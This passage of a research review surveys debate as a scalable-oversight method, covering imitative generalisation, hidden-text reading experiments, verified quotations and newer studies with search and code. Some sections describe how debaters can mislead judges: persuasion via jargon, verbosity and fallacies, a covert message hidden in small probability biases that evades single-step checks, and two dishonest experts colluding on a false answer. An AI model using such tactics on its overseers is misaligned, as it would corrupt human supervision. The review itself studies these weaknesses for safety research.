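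Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. If a rule of thumb keeps giving good results, training strengthens it, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Barnes told Filan that the resulting model has an intuition it cannot justify in a debate.

In principle, the debaters could settle a dispute about such a rule by repeatedly halving the training data until one example is left, which takes only about 40 rounds even for a trillion examples. But they must know how well the rule did on each part of the data, and an efficient model will have discarded that information. Similarly, someone who has read the list of coin tosses might remember roughly how many were heads but not the individual tosses. The debaters would have to reread the data for every such dispute.

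In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes concluded from this work that debate may let people check arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but that those arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments of that size. To supervise a model that makes such decisions, people would need some other way to trust what it has learned from data.

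Human experts also have knowledge of this kind. Filan mentioned his father, who sometimes gives experience as his only reason for a claim. Barnes thought AI systems might be better than people at explaining how they reached a conclusion. People may forget their reasoning because remembering it was never very useful to them, while debate training rewards a model for explaining its reasoning convincingly. This could let models argue for more of what they know. It would not help with a rule supported only by its past success, because the model would still need the record of that success.

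Buhl and colleagues treated the problem as unsolved in 2025. They worry that some true statements have no compelling deductive argument, one whose conclusion follows step by step from claims the judge can accept. People or models may be able to learn such truths only by seeing many examples. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially likely for research taste, a sense of which ideas and plans are worth pursuing. This matters for their proposal because its AI system would do research.

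They also consider the possibility that an argument exists but is so large that training a model to find and defend it would take too long. This seems to better describe a rule that has worked in a million recorded cases, since the records themselves are the argument. Research taste may be harder to defend, because researchers rarely record their hunches and how they turned out. Without such records, even unlimited time for debate would not help.

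Debate can answer fewer questions if some true answers have no good argument for them. Buhl and colleagues worry more about false answers that have good arguments. A debater might use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, as with "the iceberg" in the physics trials. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, has no cross-examination to expose this. They do not know how common either problem would be, and they ask for studies of how many questions in AI research are hard to answer by deductive argument.

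### Writing down what the data teach

Paul Christiano, who worked on the physics trials, proposed going through the data once to produce a body of beliefs, called z, that people can read and use in debates. Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). If two debaters disagree about whether to approach a physics problem through energy or forces, the judge can consult z about problems of that kind.

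Barnes's example is again the classifier that has seen huskies only in snow, and now has to label new photographs of huskies on grass. The people who label the photographs do not know the breeds, and z is a set of written instructions for telling them apart. The best instructions, z*, are those with the highest total score:

z* = argmax over z of [ log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ]

P(z) is the probability people give to the instructions z before they see any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that people following those instructions give to the correct label y for a photograph x. Σ means adding up these scores over all the labelled photographs, and "argmax" means the z that makes the whole expression largest. This is the most probable z under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. People find it hard to state such probabilities directly, so they would compare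 pairs of options, and a model would learn to predict their judgements.

The table compares two rules, using invented figures and natural logarithms. Under the wolf rule, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under the snow rule, a husky is whatever appears in a snowy picture. There are 100 photographs, and people given either rule assign each correct label a probability of 95 per cent.

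| | Wolf rule | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −6.9 | −13.8 |
| Score on the 100 photographs | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Total | −12.0 | −18.9 |

Both rules fit the data equally well, so people choose the wolf rule because they find it more plausible. They then use it to label a random sample of the new photographs, including some of huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate their labels. People now make the generalisation from snow to grass, so the model only has to label more photographs like those in the sample. People can check any of its answers by applying the rule themselves.

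Data can also overrule people's first impressions. Suppose some huskies do not look much like wolves, so that people who follow the wolf rule give the correct label a probability of only 90 per cent on average, while the snow rule still gives 95 per cent. The snow rule would then overtake the wolf rule after about 128 photographs. How plausible people find a rule therefore matters most when rival rules fit the data about equally well. A few labelled photographs of huskies on grass would distinguish these two rules directly. Without such photographs, the method relies on plausibility, and it will choose the wrong rule if people find that rule more plausible.

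Some of the beliefs in z may have no explanation and be included only because they fit the data. Barnes mentioned physical constants and useful principles for understanding history as examples. A statement of what a slinky does could be included for the same reason, with the videos as data. For forecasting, z might contain a few pages on how to extend trends, which people would test on questions from past years and then apply to questions about coming years. A debate could end with a leaf claim about what z contains. But z can only summarise the data, so it would not help settle how a coin landed if nobody has looked at it.

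### Why the method remains a proposal

Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. It needs a z that can hold everything a neural network could learn, that people can understand, and that a computer can search for efficiently. Ordinary text does badly on all three. A written account of everything an image model knows would be extremely long, and Barnes doubted that text could usefully convey what a model has learned about how proteins fold. Text is also hard to improve automatically, because developers cannot calculate how each small change to the words would affect the score, as they can with the numbers in a network.

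The length of z alone may be manageable, because debaters could point the judge to the passage needed to label a given photograph. For knowledge that does not fit into words, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* suggests that z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as which one detects dogs' ears. These notes could be wrong without affecting the network's performance on the training photographs. For example, someone could label the part that detects snow as a husky detector. People would have to notice that this part does not respond to ears, fur or tails, and rate z as less plausible. It is unclear what notes would let them do this for a large network.

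This version of z is close to microscope AI, a proposal to study what a network has learned and use that knowledge without running the network. By 2022, both Christiano and Irving expected a successful z to look much like a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If they are right, most of the difficulty lies in understanding neural networks, and imitative generalisation does not avoid that difficulty.

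Even if people could read every part of z, they would still have to judge how plausible it is as a whole. Suppose z contains 1,000 claims, and people think that each is 99 per cent likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 99 per cent. The right figure depends on how the claims are related, and people can consider only a few of them at a time.

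Checking small groups of claims does not solve this. A guide to 100 breeds of dog might claim that each breed is heavier than the next, and that the last is heavier than the first. These 100 claims cannot all be true, but any 99 of them could be, so a reader who checked them ten at a time would never find the contradiction. Debaters could point it out if they noticed it, but a debate about the plausibility of z can have the same hidden flaws as any other long debate.

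People are also often poor judges of which claims are plausible, which is one reason scientists run experiments. Supporters of the method can reply that people may use any help they trust, including debate, and that nobody has a better starting point. This is a reasonable defence of using human judgement, but it does not make that judgement accurate in subjects where people have little experience.

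z could also be an instruction to copy the answers of a large neural network. This would fit the data extremely well but explain nothing, and people would again have to trust the network on new cases. They could give such a z a very low prior probability, but the penalty would have to be enormous. If copying makes each correct answer only 0.1 per cent more likely, in relative terms, than a readable z does, then a million examples would favour copying by more than 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1. A readable z would therefore have to fit the data almost as well as the network. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work.

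Researchers still refer to the idea, but on the forum where Barnes's explanation appeared, the references to it from 2026 are comments on other people's posts, and none tests the method. Other work has continued on the broader problem that the same training data can lead a model to behave in different ways on new cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave, after general training and before alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

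This shows that written material can influence what a model learns from ambiguous data. But in that work, developers write the specification, and it concerns the model's values. Imitative generalisation would have to find z by searching for beliefs that fit the data, and people would have to be able to use z to predict new cases.

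## Experiments with verified quotations

A debater who knows a fact can sometimes show it to the judge instead of arguing for it. The original proposal for debate relied on this for material too large for a judge to read. Researchers have used this approach since 2018, first with pixels and then with quotations from short stories. Software guarantees that each pixel or quotation is genuine, but the debaters choose which ones the judge sees.

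### Revealing a digit one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the picture, but the judge did not. One debater named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose any bright pixel but could not alter it.

Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise digits from a few random pixels and used it as the judge. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. The honest debater had to win against all nine wrong digits, so the improvement did not come from narrowing the judge's choice to two answers.

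The debaters were search programs that could try out thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so the result applies to very strong debaters and a weak judge. The result also depended on making the liar name a digit at the start. In a version where the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. A liar who had not named a digit could steer the judge towards whichever wrong one still fitted the pixels.

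Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, the judge easily mistook a 5 for an 8. The two share many strokes, but a 5 has a gap where an 8 has another stroke. The rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater could not show that the gap was dark. Text has a similar limit, because a debater cannot use a quotation to show that a document lacks a sentence.

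### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Most of the later experiments use QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, including science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. On its hard questions, most people who have 45 seconds to look at the text choose a wrong answer, while people with unlimited time choose the right one. The researchers keep the right answer and a tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each debater.

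In the main design, the debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the lines they quote. This gap represents the difference in knowledge between an advanced AI system and its supervisor. Fiction is useful because judges can rarely guess the answer from what they already know.

A verified quotation is a passage that software has confirmed appears word for word in a source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters mark their quotations from a story, and a program labels exact matches as verified and anything else as unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a liar could make up a different version of the story and the judge could not find out. The judge would be in the same position as with the hidden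 coin.

The experiments also limit how much the debaters can quote. Otherwise they could keep quoting until the judge had read the whole story, and the information gap would disappear.

### Early studies in which arguments did not help

The first studies gave judges some access to the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to look through the story and choose between the answers. Sometimes they had only the story, sometimes also the excerpts, and sometimes both the excerpts and the arguments.

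The excerpts helped the workers, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting alternative. On these questions, the workers were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the excerpts, and 71.7 per cent with the excerpts and the arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

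The opposing writers had not responded to each other, and replies might have made their arguments more useful. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding counter-arguments with their own excerpts. They also selected 16 of the better judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. These judges chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2 per cent when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

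### Later studies in which debate helped

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, and then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

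log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first part is a proper scoring rule, which means that judges get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, so Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 per cent. The debates were shorter and revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of the story, compared with 5.8 per cent in consultancies.

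The scores are less impressive, averaging −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, when a judge who gave each answer 50 per cent and stopped at once would score −1. They are low because the scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes and the judges were often too confident. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. The comparison with consultancy was also imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began and the participants changed over time.

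Michael and colleagues found that debate had no benefit over consultancy when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less new material than people did and was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer than if it argued for the right one.

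Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. For each turn, the debater wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. The judges were people or AI models, and none could see the story. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent.

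Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, while making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. This supports the claim that lies are easier to refute than to defend, at least for these stories. But earlier training had encouraged the debaters to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. A model without that tendency might have lied more successfully.

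The table compares the studies, using percentages of correct verdicts.

| Study | Judges | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People who could skim the story | 73.3 (story and excerpts) | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People who could skim the story | 74.8 (story and excerpts) | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People who could not see the story | 74 (consultancy) | 84 |
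| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People who could not see the story | 78 (consultancy) | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models that could not see the story | 54 (consultancy) | 76 |

These results come from AI models that are several generations old. Current models are much better both at finding evidence in a long text and at writing persuasively.

### What the quotations and the opponent each add

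Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better than the earlier ones partly because judges could ask questions and because a liar always had to expect another reply. Later results do little to support either explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that one round of debate worked as well as two.

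Michael and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier studies could skim the story, and may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments. This explanation seems more plausible. The studies also measured different things. The early ones gave judges the excerpts in both conditions and measured what the arguments added. The later ones compared a full debate, including its quotations, with a consultancy or with no help.

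In a further test with AI judges, Khan and colleagues separated the effects of quotations and arguments. The judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw both, and worst when they saw only arguments. This agrees with the early studies. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments seems to come from the parts of the story that the judge reads.

An opponent still matters because it affects which parts of the text the judge sees. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together, but they had no reason to quote anything that counted against their answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also covers "double consultancy", in which the judge hears one consultant for each answer but the two do not reply to each other. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5 per cent of the time with one consultant,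 82.2 per cent with two and 82.5 per cent with a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent. Hearing a case for both answers accounted for nearly all of debate's gain over a single consultant on easy questions, and more than half of it on hard ones, where the replies also helped.

### Why judges still made mistakes

Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and recorded one or more causes for each error. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence.

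In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had not presented an important piece of evidence when it was needed. In Khan and colleagues' debates between AI models, the most common cause of error was also a weak case for the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as debaters become more skilful, though they note that dishonest debaters would become more skilful too. The problem may also grow with the amount of text, because a debater can read a short story several times but may miss the decisive sentence in a million documents.

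Other mistakes were the judge's own. In 38 per cent of the failed debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, which shows that even a well-chosen quotation may have no effect. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after a single round or right after switching to the other answer, so nobody could challenge the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases.

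### What a matching quotation proves

Systems that answer questions without an opponent can also use verified quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from the AI company DeepMind. It looked up the question on Google and wrote an answer followed by a supporting passage from one of the web pages it found. During the passage, the software allowed only words that continued an exact quotation from one of those pages, so GopherCite could not misquote.

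Human raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the answer was true. The best versions of the system met both conditions for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system could decline the roughly 30 per cent of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to about 90 and 80 per cent.

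The quotations did not make GopherCite more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers. Raters could count an answer as supported if a document stated it, even if the document was about a fictional world. The system also sometimes quoted misleading passages from authoritative sources. Menick and colleagues suggested that debate might help, since an opponent could object to a misleading quotation.

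A match proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. Suppose Bob quotes the passport office's website to show that the expedited service takes two weeks. Software can confirm that the sentence is there, but not that the office still meets this target or that the next sentence doesn't exclude first-time applicants. Alice can quote the next sentence if it does exclude them, but neither debater can quote anything that reveals a backlog the office hasn't announced.

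### Two accurate quotations and a false answer

A question from the second study by Parrish and colleagues shows how accurate quotations can support a false answer. In the story, an alien ship has trapped a group of people, and the question asks what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with the bounty hunters who are after the group.

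The writer who defended the wrong answer used two quotations. In one, the ship says, "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". In the other, a passenger repeats this remark and asks what it indicates. The writer concluded that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. Both quotations are accurate, but many other captors would want the same thing.

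The opposing writer replied with another line from the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you". This gives a reason other than a bounty for the masters to want the passengers unharmed. The counter-quotation works because the masters' purpose is stated in the story and the opponent found the passage.

If the story had never explained what the masters wanted, the honest writer could only have said that it does not mention bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove. The judge could still ask the other side for a line that mentions them and treat a failure to produce one as evidence. That is reasonable when the other side has read the whole text and would gain from finding such a line, but the evidence is much weaker when the text is too long to search properly.

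### The same facts in more persuasive words

Even when both sides stick to the facts, the way they present them can influence the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had to support their claims with evidence from the story, which the judges had not read.

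The researchers first produced an ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, while keeping the other side's words unchanged. They did this in four ways:

- Verbosity made the arguments longer.
- Jargon made them sound more expert.
- Fallacies introduced errors such as a false choice between two options.
- Anchoring took advantage of people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive.

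The altered side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. With two versions of each alteration, this gave 64 altered debates besides the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

On average, the alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself. The study therefore provides good evidence that the techniques as a group affected judges, but does not show which of them did.

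The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and of none in the other, so they selected for alterations that worked. The verbose versions also added a supporting reason rather than only stating the same case at greater length. More importantly, the other side's replies came from the original debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon in the altered arguments, which debate relies on opponents to do. The study shows that judges are vulnerable to these techniques when nobody objects to them, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

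Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain the difference, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first may also have been easier.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist for assessing the evidence, the logic and each side's response to the other before reaching a verdict. They also note that people who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Directing judges towards such evidence might help, though people who are better at solving mysteries may already pay more attention to it. Liu and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

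### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A debater can also influence what the judge believes about something other than the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly says it is unsafe wins. But that debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence that suggests this, all of which may be true.

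Suppose, to adapt a search problem from their paper, that an inspection report lists 40 faults, any one of which would prove the bridge unsafe. Either 30 of them come from poor maintenance or only 10 do. If the debater quotes a fault at random, the chance that it comes from poor maintenance is three in four in the first case and one in four in the second. The judge therefore learns something from the quotation about maintenance as well as safety. But a debater who chooses the fault deliberately can make poor maintenance look common even when it is rare.

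A counter-quotation may not correct this. In the alien ship debate, the opponent had a reason to correct the misleading impression because it supported the wrong answer. In the bridge debate, the cause of the damage does not affect who wins, so the opponent gains nothing by quoting the other 30 faults.

Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version using doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in which Alice states a probability at each random step. She can reveal a hidden yes or no unrelated to the verdict by adding a small amount, Δ, to each probability to signal yes, or subtracting it to signal no. If Δ is small enough, the judge will not catch her by checking a single step, and her chance of winning hardly changes.

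Holland and colleagues prove that the information she reveals over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it approaches full information about the hidden answer. The proof assumes that the true probability at each step is between 1 and 99 per cent. Their theorem allows any Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, when K, which measures how sensitive the result is to small errors, is 1. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. She could therefore reveal a lot in this way only if the debate were very long.

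As a remedy, they let Bob challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, leaving any constant bias visible. The smallest bias this test can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so averaging over 10,000 steps makes it 100 times smaller. A debater with a detectable bias then wins at most once in 150 debates, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The judge has more work to do, because checking the average requires checking every step in it. The test also detects only a steady bias in one direction, so Alice could evade it with a pattern of overstatements and understatements that cancel out.

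This work measures how much an observer could infer from the debate, not what a human judge would notice or believe. It includes no experiment with people. The bridge example is closer to ordinary persuasion than the theorem is, and nobody has shown that averaging would work for a choice of quotations. There is no agreed numerical measure of how strongly a true quotation favours one explanation.

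### When there is nothing to quote

In the reading experiments, the text contains the answer, and everyone accepts it as the authority on what happened. Outside fiction, the source may be wrong, and a model may know things from its training that it cannot trace to any source. If the judge can already read everything the debaters can, as in experiments without a hidden text, a quotation may direct the judge's attention but gives the judge no new information.

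Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need different kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could run computer programs or, for unsettled scientific questions, propose experiments. Verified quotations can settle a question only if a trusted text already contains the answer. For example, if nobody has tested which of two sun creams lasts longer in sea water, the debaters can quote every relevant textbook accurately and the judge still won't know.

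## Experiments without a hidden text, and with search and code

In the experiments with hidden stories, much of debate's benefit came from the lines that debaters quoted. If the judge can see everything the debaters can, or if no text contains the answer, debate has to help in another way. A debater may notice a mistake the judge would have missed, or remember a fact the judge never knew. In some experiments, debaters can also calculate or search for an answer.

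### Removing the information gap

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debates with and without a hidden text. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, which fall into three types:

- In three collections, the debaters could read an article and the judge saw only their arguments and verified quotations.
- Five collections covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. There was no article, so the debaters and the judge had the same information.
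- One collection asked about images that everyone could see.

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. Most of the judges were weaker models. Judges also answered after a consultancy and with no help.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types, but this is a weak test because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge working alone is more demanding. On questions about a hidden article, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, and better still when they could read the article themselves.

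Without an article, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain was small enough to be due to chance. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate made no clear difference on the image questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may have prepared them to answer questions directly but not to assess debates.

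The researchers also looked at cases where the AI argued for its own answer. Judges agreed with a lone consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers but slightly more likely to reject right ones. On the questions without an article, the debater's own answer was right 84 per cent of the time, so rejecting even slightly more right answers could cancel out the benefit.

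### A critic that knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

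The study scores judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The table shows how many percentage points the critic added to this average. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of their responses.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
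|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Because only two pairings failed, and neither condition was met in either, the study cannot show which matters more. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler ones, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair.

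A good criticism in these debates gave the judge something small to check, such as an input on which the critic said the program would fail. The judge could then trace what the program did with that input. Nobody had to quote a document, because the problem and the program contained the evidence. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

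### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge's accuracy after a debate may reflect what the judge already knew. An accuracy of 92 per cent would be impressive if the judge had started at 50 per cent, but not if it had started at 92. Debates about a story hidden from the judge largely avoid this problem, but with factual questions researchers need to measure each judge's beliefs before the debate.

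Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did this with 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. This let them count how many people the debates corrected and how many they misled.

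The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after a debate. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went down, though anyone who saw only the final figures would conclude that it benefited more from debate than people did. The AI models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had little to gain.

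The people who read debates started below 50 per cent, so they would have improved even by replacing their first choice with a coin toss. Still, they finished above 50 per cent, whereas people who talked to a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialists in the subjects checked them.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In another condition, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief. Its overall accuracy barely changed after a debate, from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent. But accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when the belief was true, and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when the belief was false. The debates seem to have pushed the model slightly further towards the belief it was given, although it may simply have been following its instructions.

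### Experts who are allowed to change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters change sides, though debaters normally have to defend one answer to the end. Two strong models answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and the researchers kept 620 questions on which exactly one model was right. For up to five turns, each model then looked for the crux, a question whose answer would substantially change the view of at least one side. After considering it, the model kept its answer or adopted the other one. A much weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

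The weaker model was right 62.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 49.2 per cent after ordinary debates, a gain of 12.9 percentage points (reported as 12.9 per cent). The gain was 21.3 points for one pair of experts and 4.3 for the other. Ordinary debate did badly, since tossing a coin between the experts' two answers would have been right half the time. Judges did better, at 57.0 per cent, when they read arguments that the two experts had made without responding to each other.

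Narrowing a dispute to a crux should give a weak judge something easier to check. However, the experts agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, so the judges seldom had anything to decide. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the experts' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the experts had agreed on the right answer. The better expert in each pair was right on 64.6 per cent of the questions at the start, so a judge that knew which expert this was would have done slightly better by always taking that expert's initial answer than by following the procedure.

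The experts also had no search engine or other outside tools. When a crux depended on a fact, neither they nor the judge could look it up, so the experts could convince each other of something false. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that the experts are generally trying to be honest, but two dishonest experts could deliberately agree on a false answer.

### Adding sources and search

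To measure what debate adds to a search tool, researchers have to compare search plus debate with search alone. Otherwise, any improvement may come from the search results alone.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o for both the debaters and the consultants, and gave it sources in both roles. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges were 68 people with strong views about the pandemic. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them.

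| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. Both conditions had sources, so the sources alone cannot explain the difference. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49.3 per cent of the time. For sceptical judges, debate's lead was only 4.7 points and may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues did not test what happens when people simply read the sources themselves.

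*MAD-Fact* (2025) removes discussion and search one at a time from an automatic fact-checking system. In the full system, several copies of GPT-4o-mini search for evidence and discuss a claim over several rounds. Without discussion, each copy responds once and the system combines the responses. The study reports two F1 scores, which penalise both missed items and false alarms, for each of two test sets. The table shows the lower score for each set.

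| Version | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and discussion | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Search without discussion | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Discussion without search | 0.57 | 0.48 |

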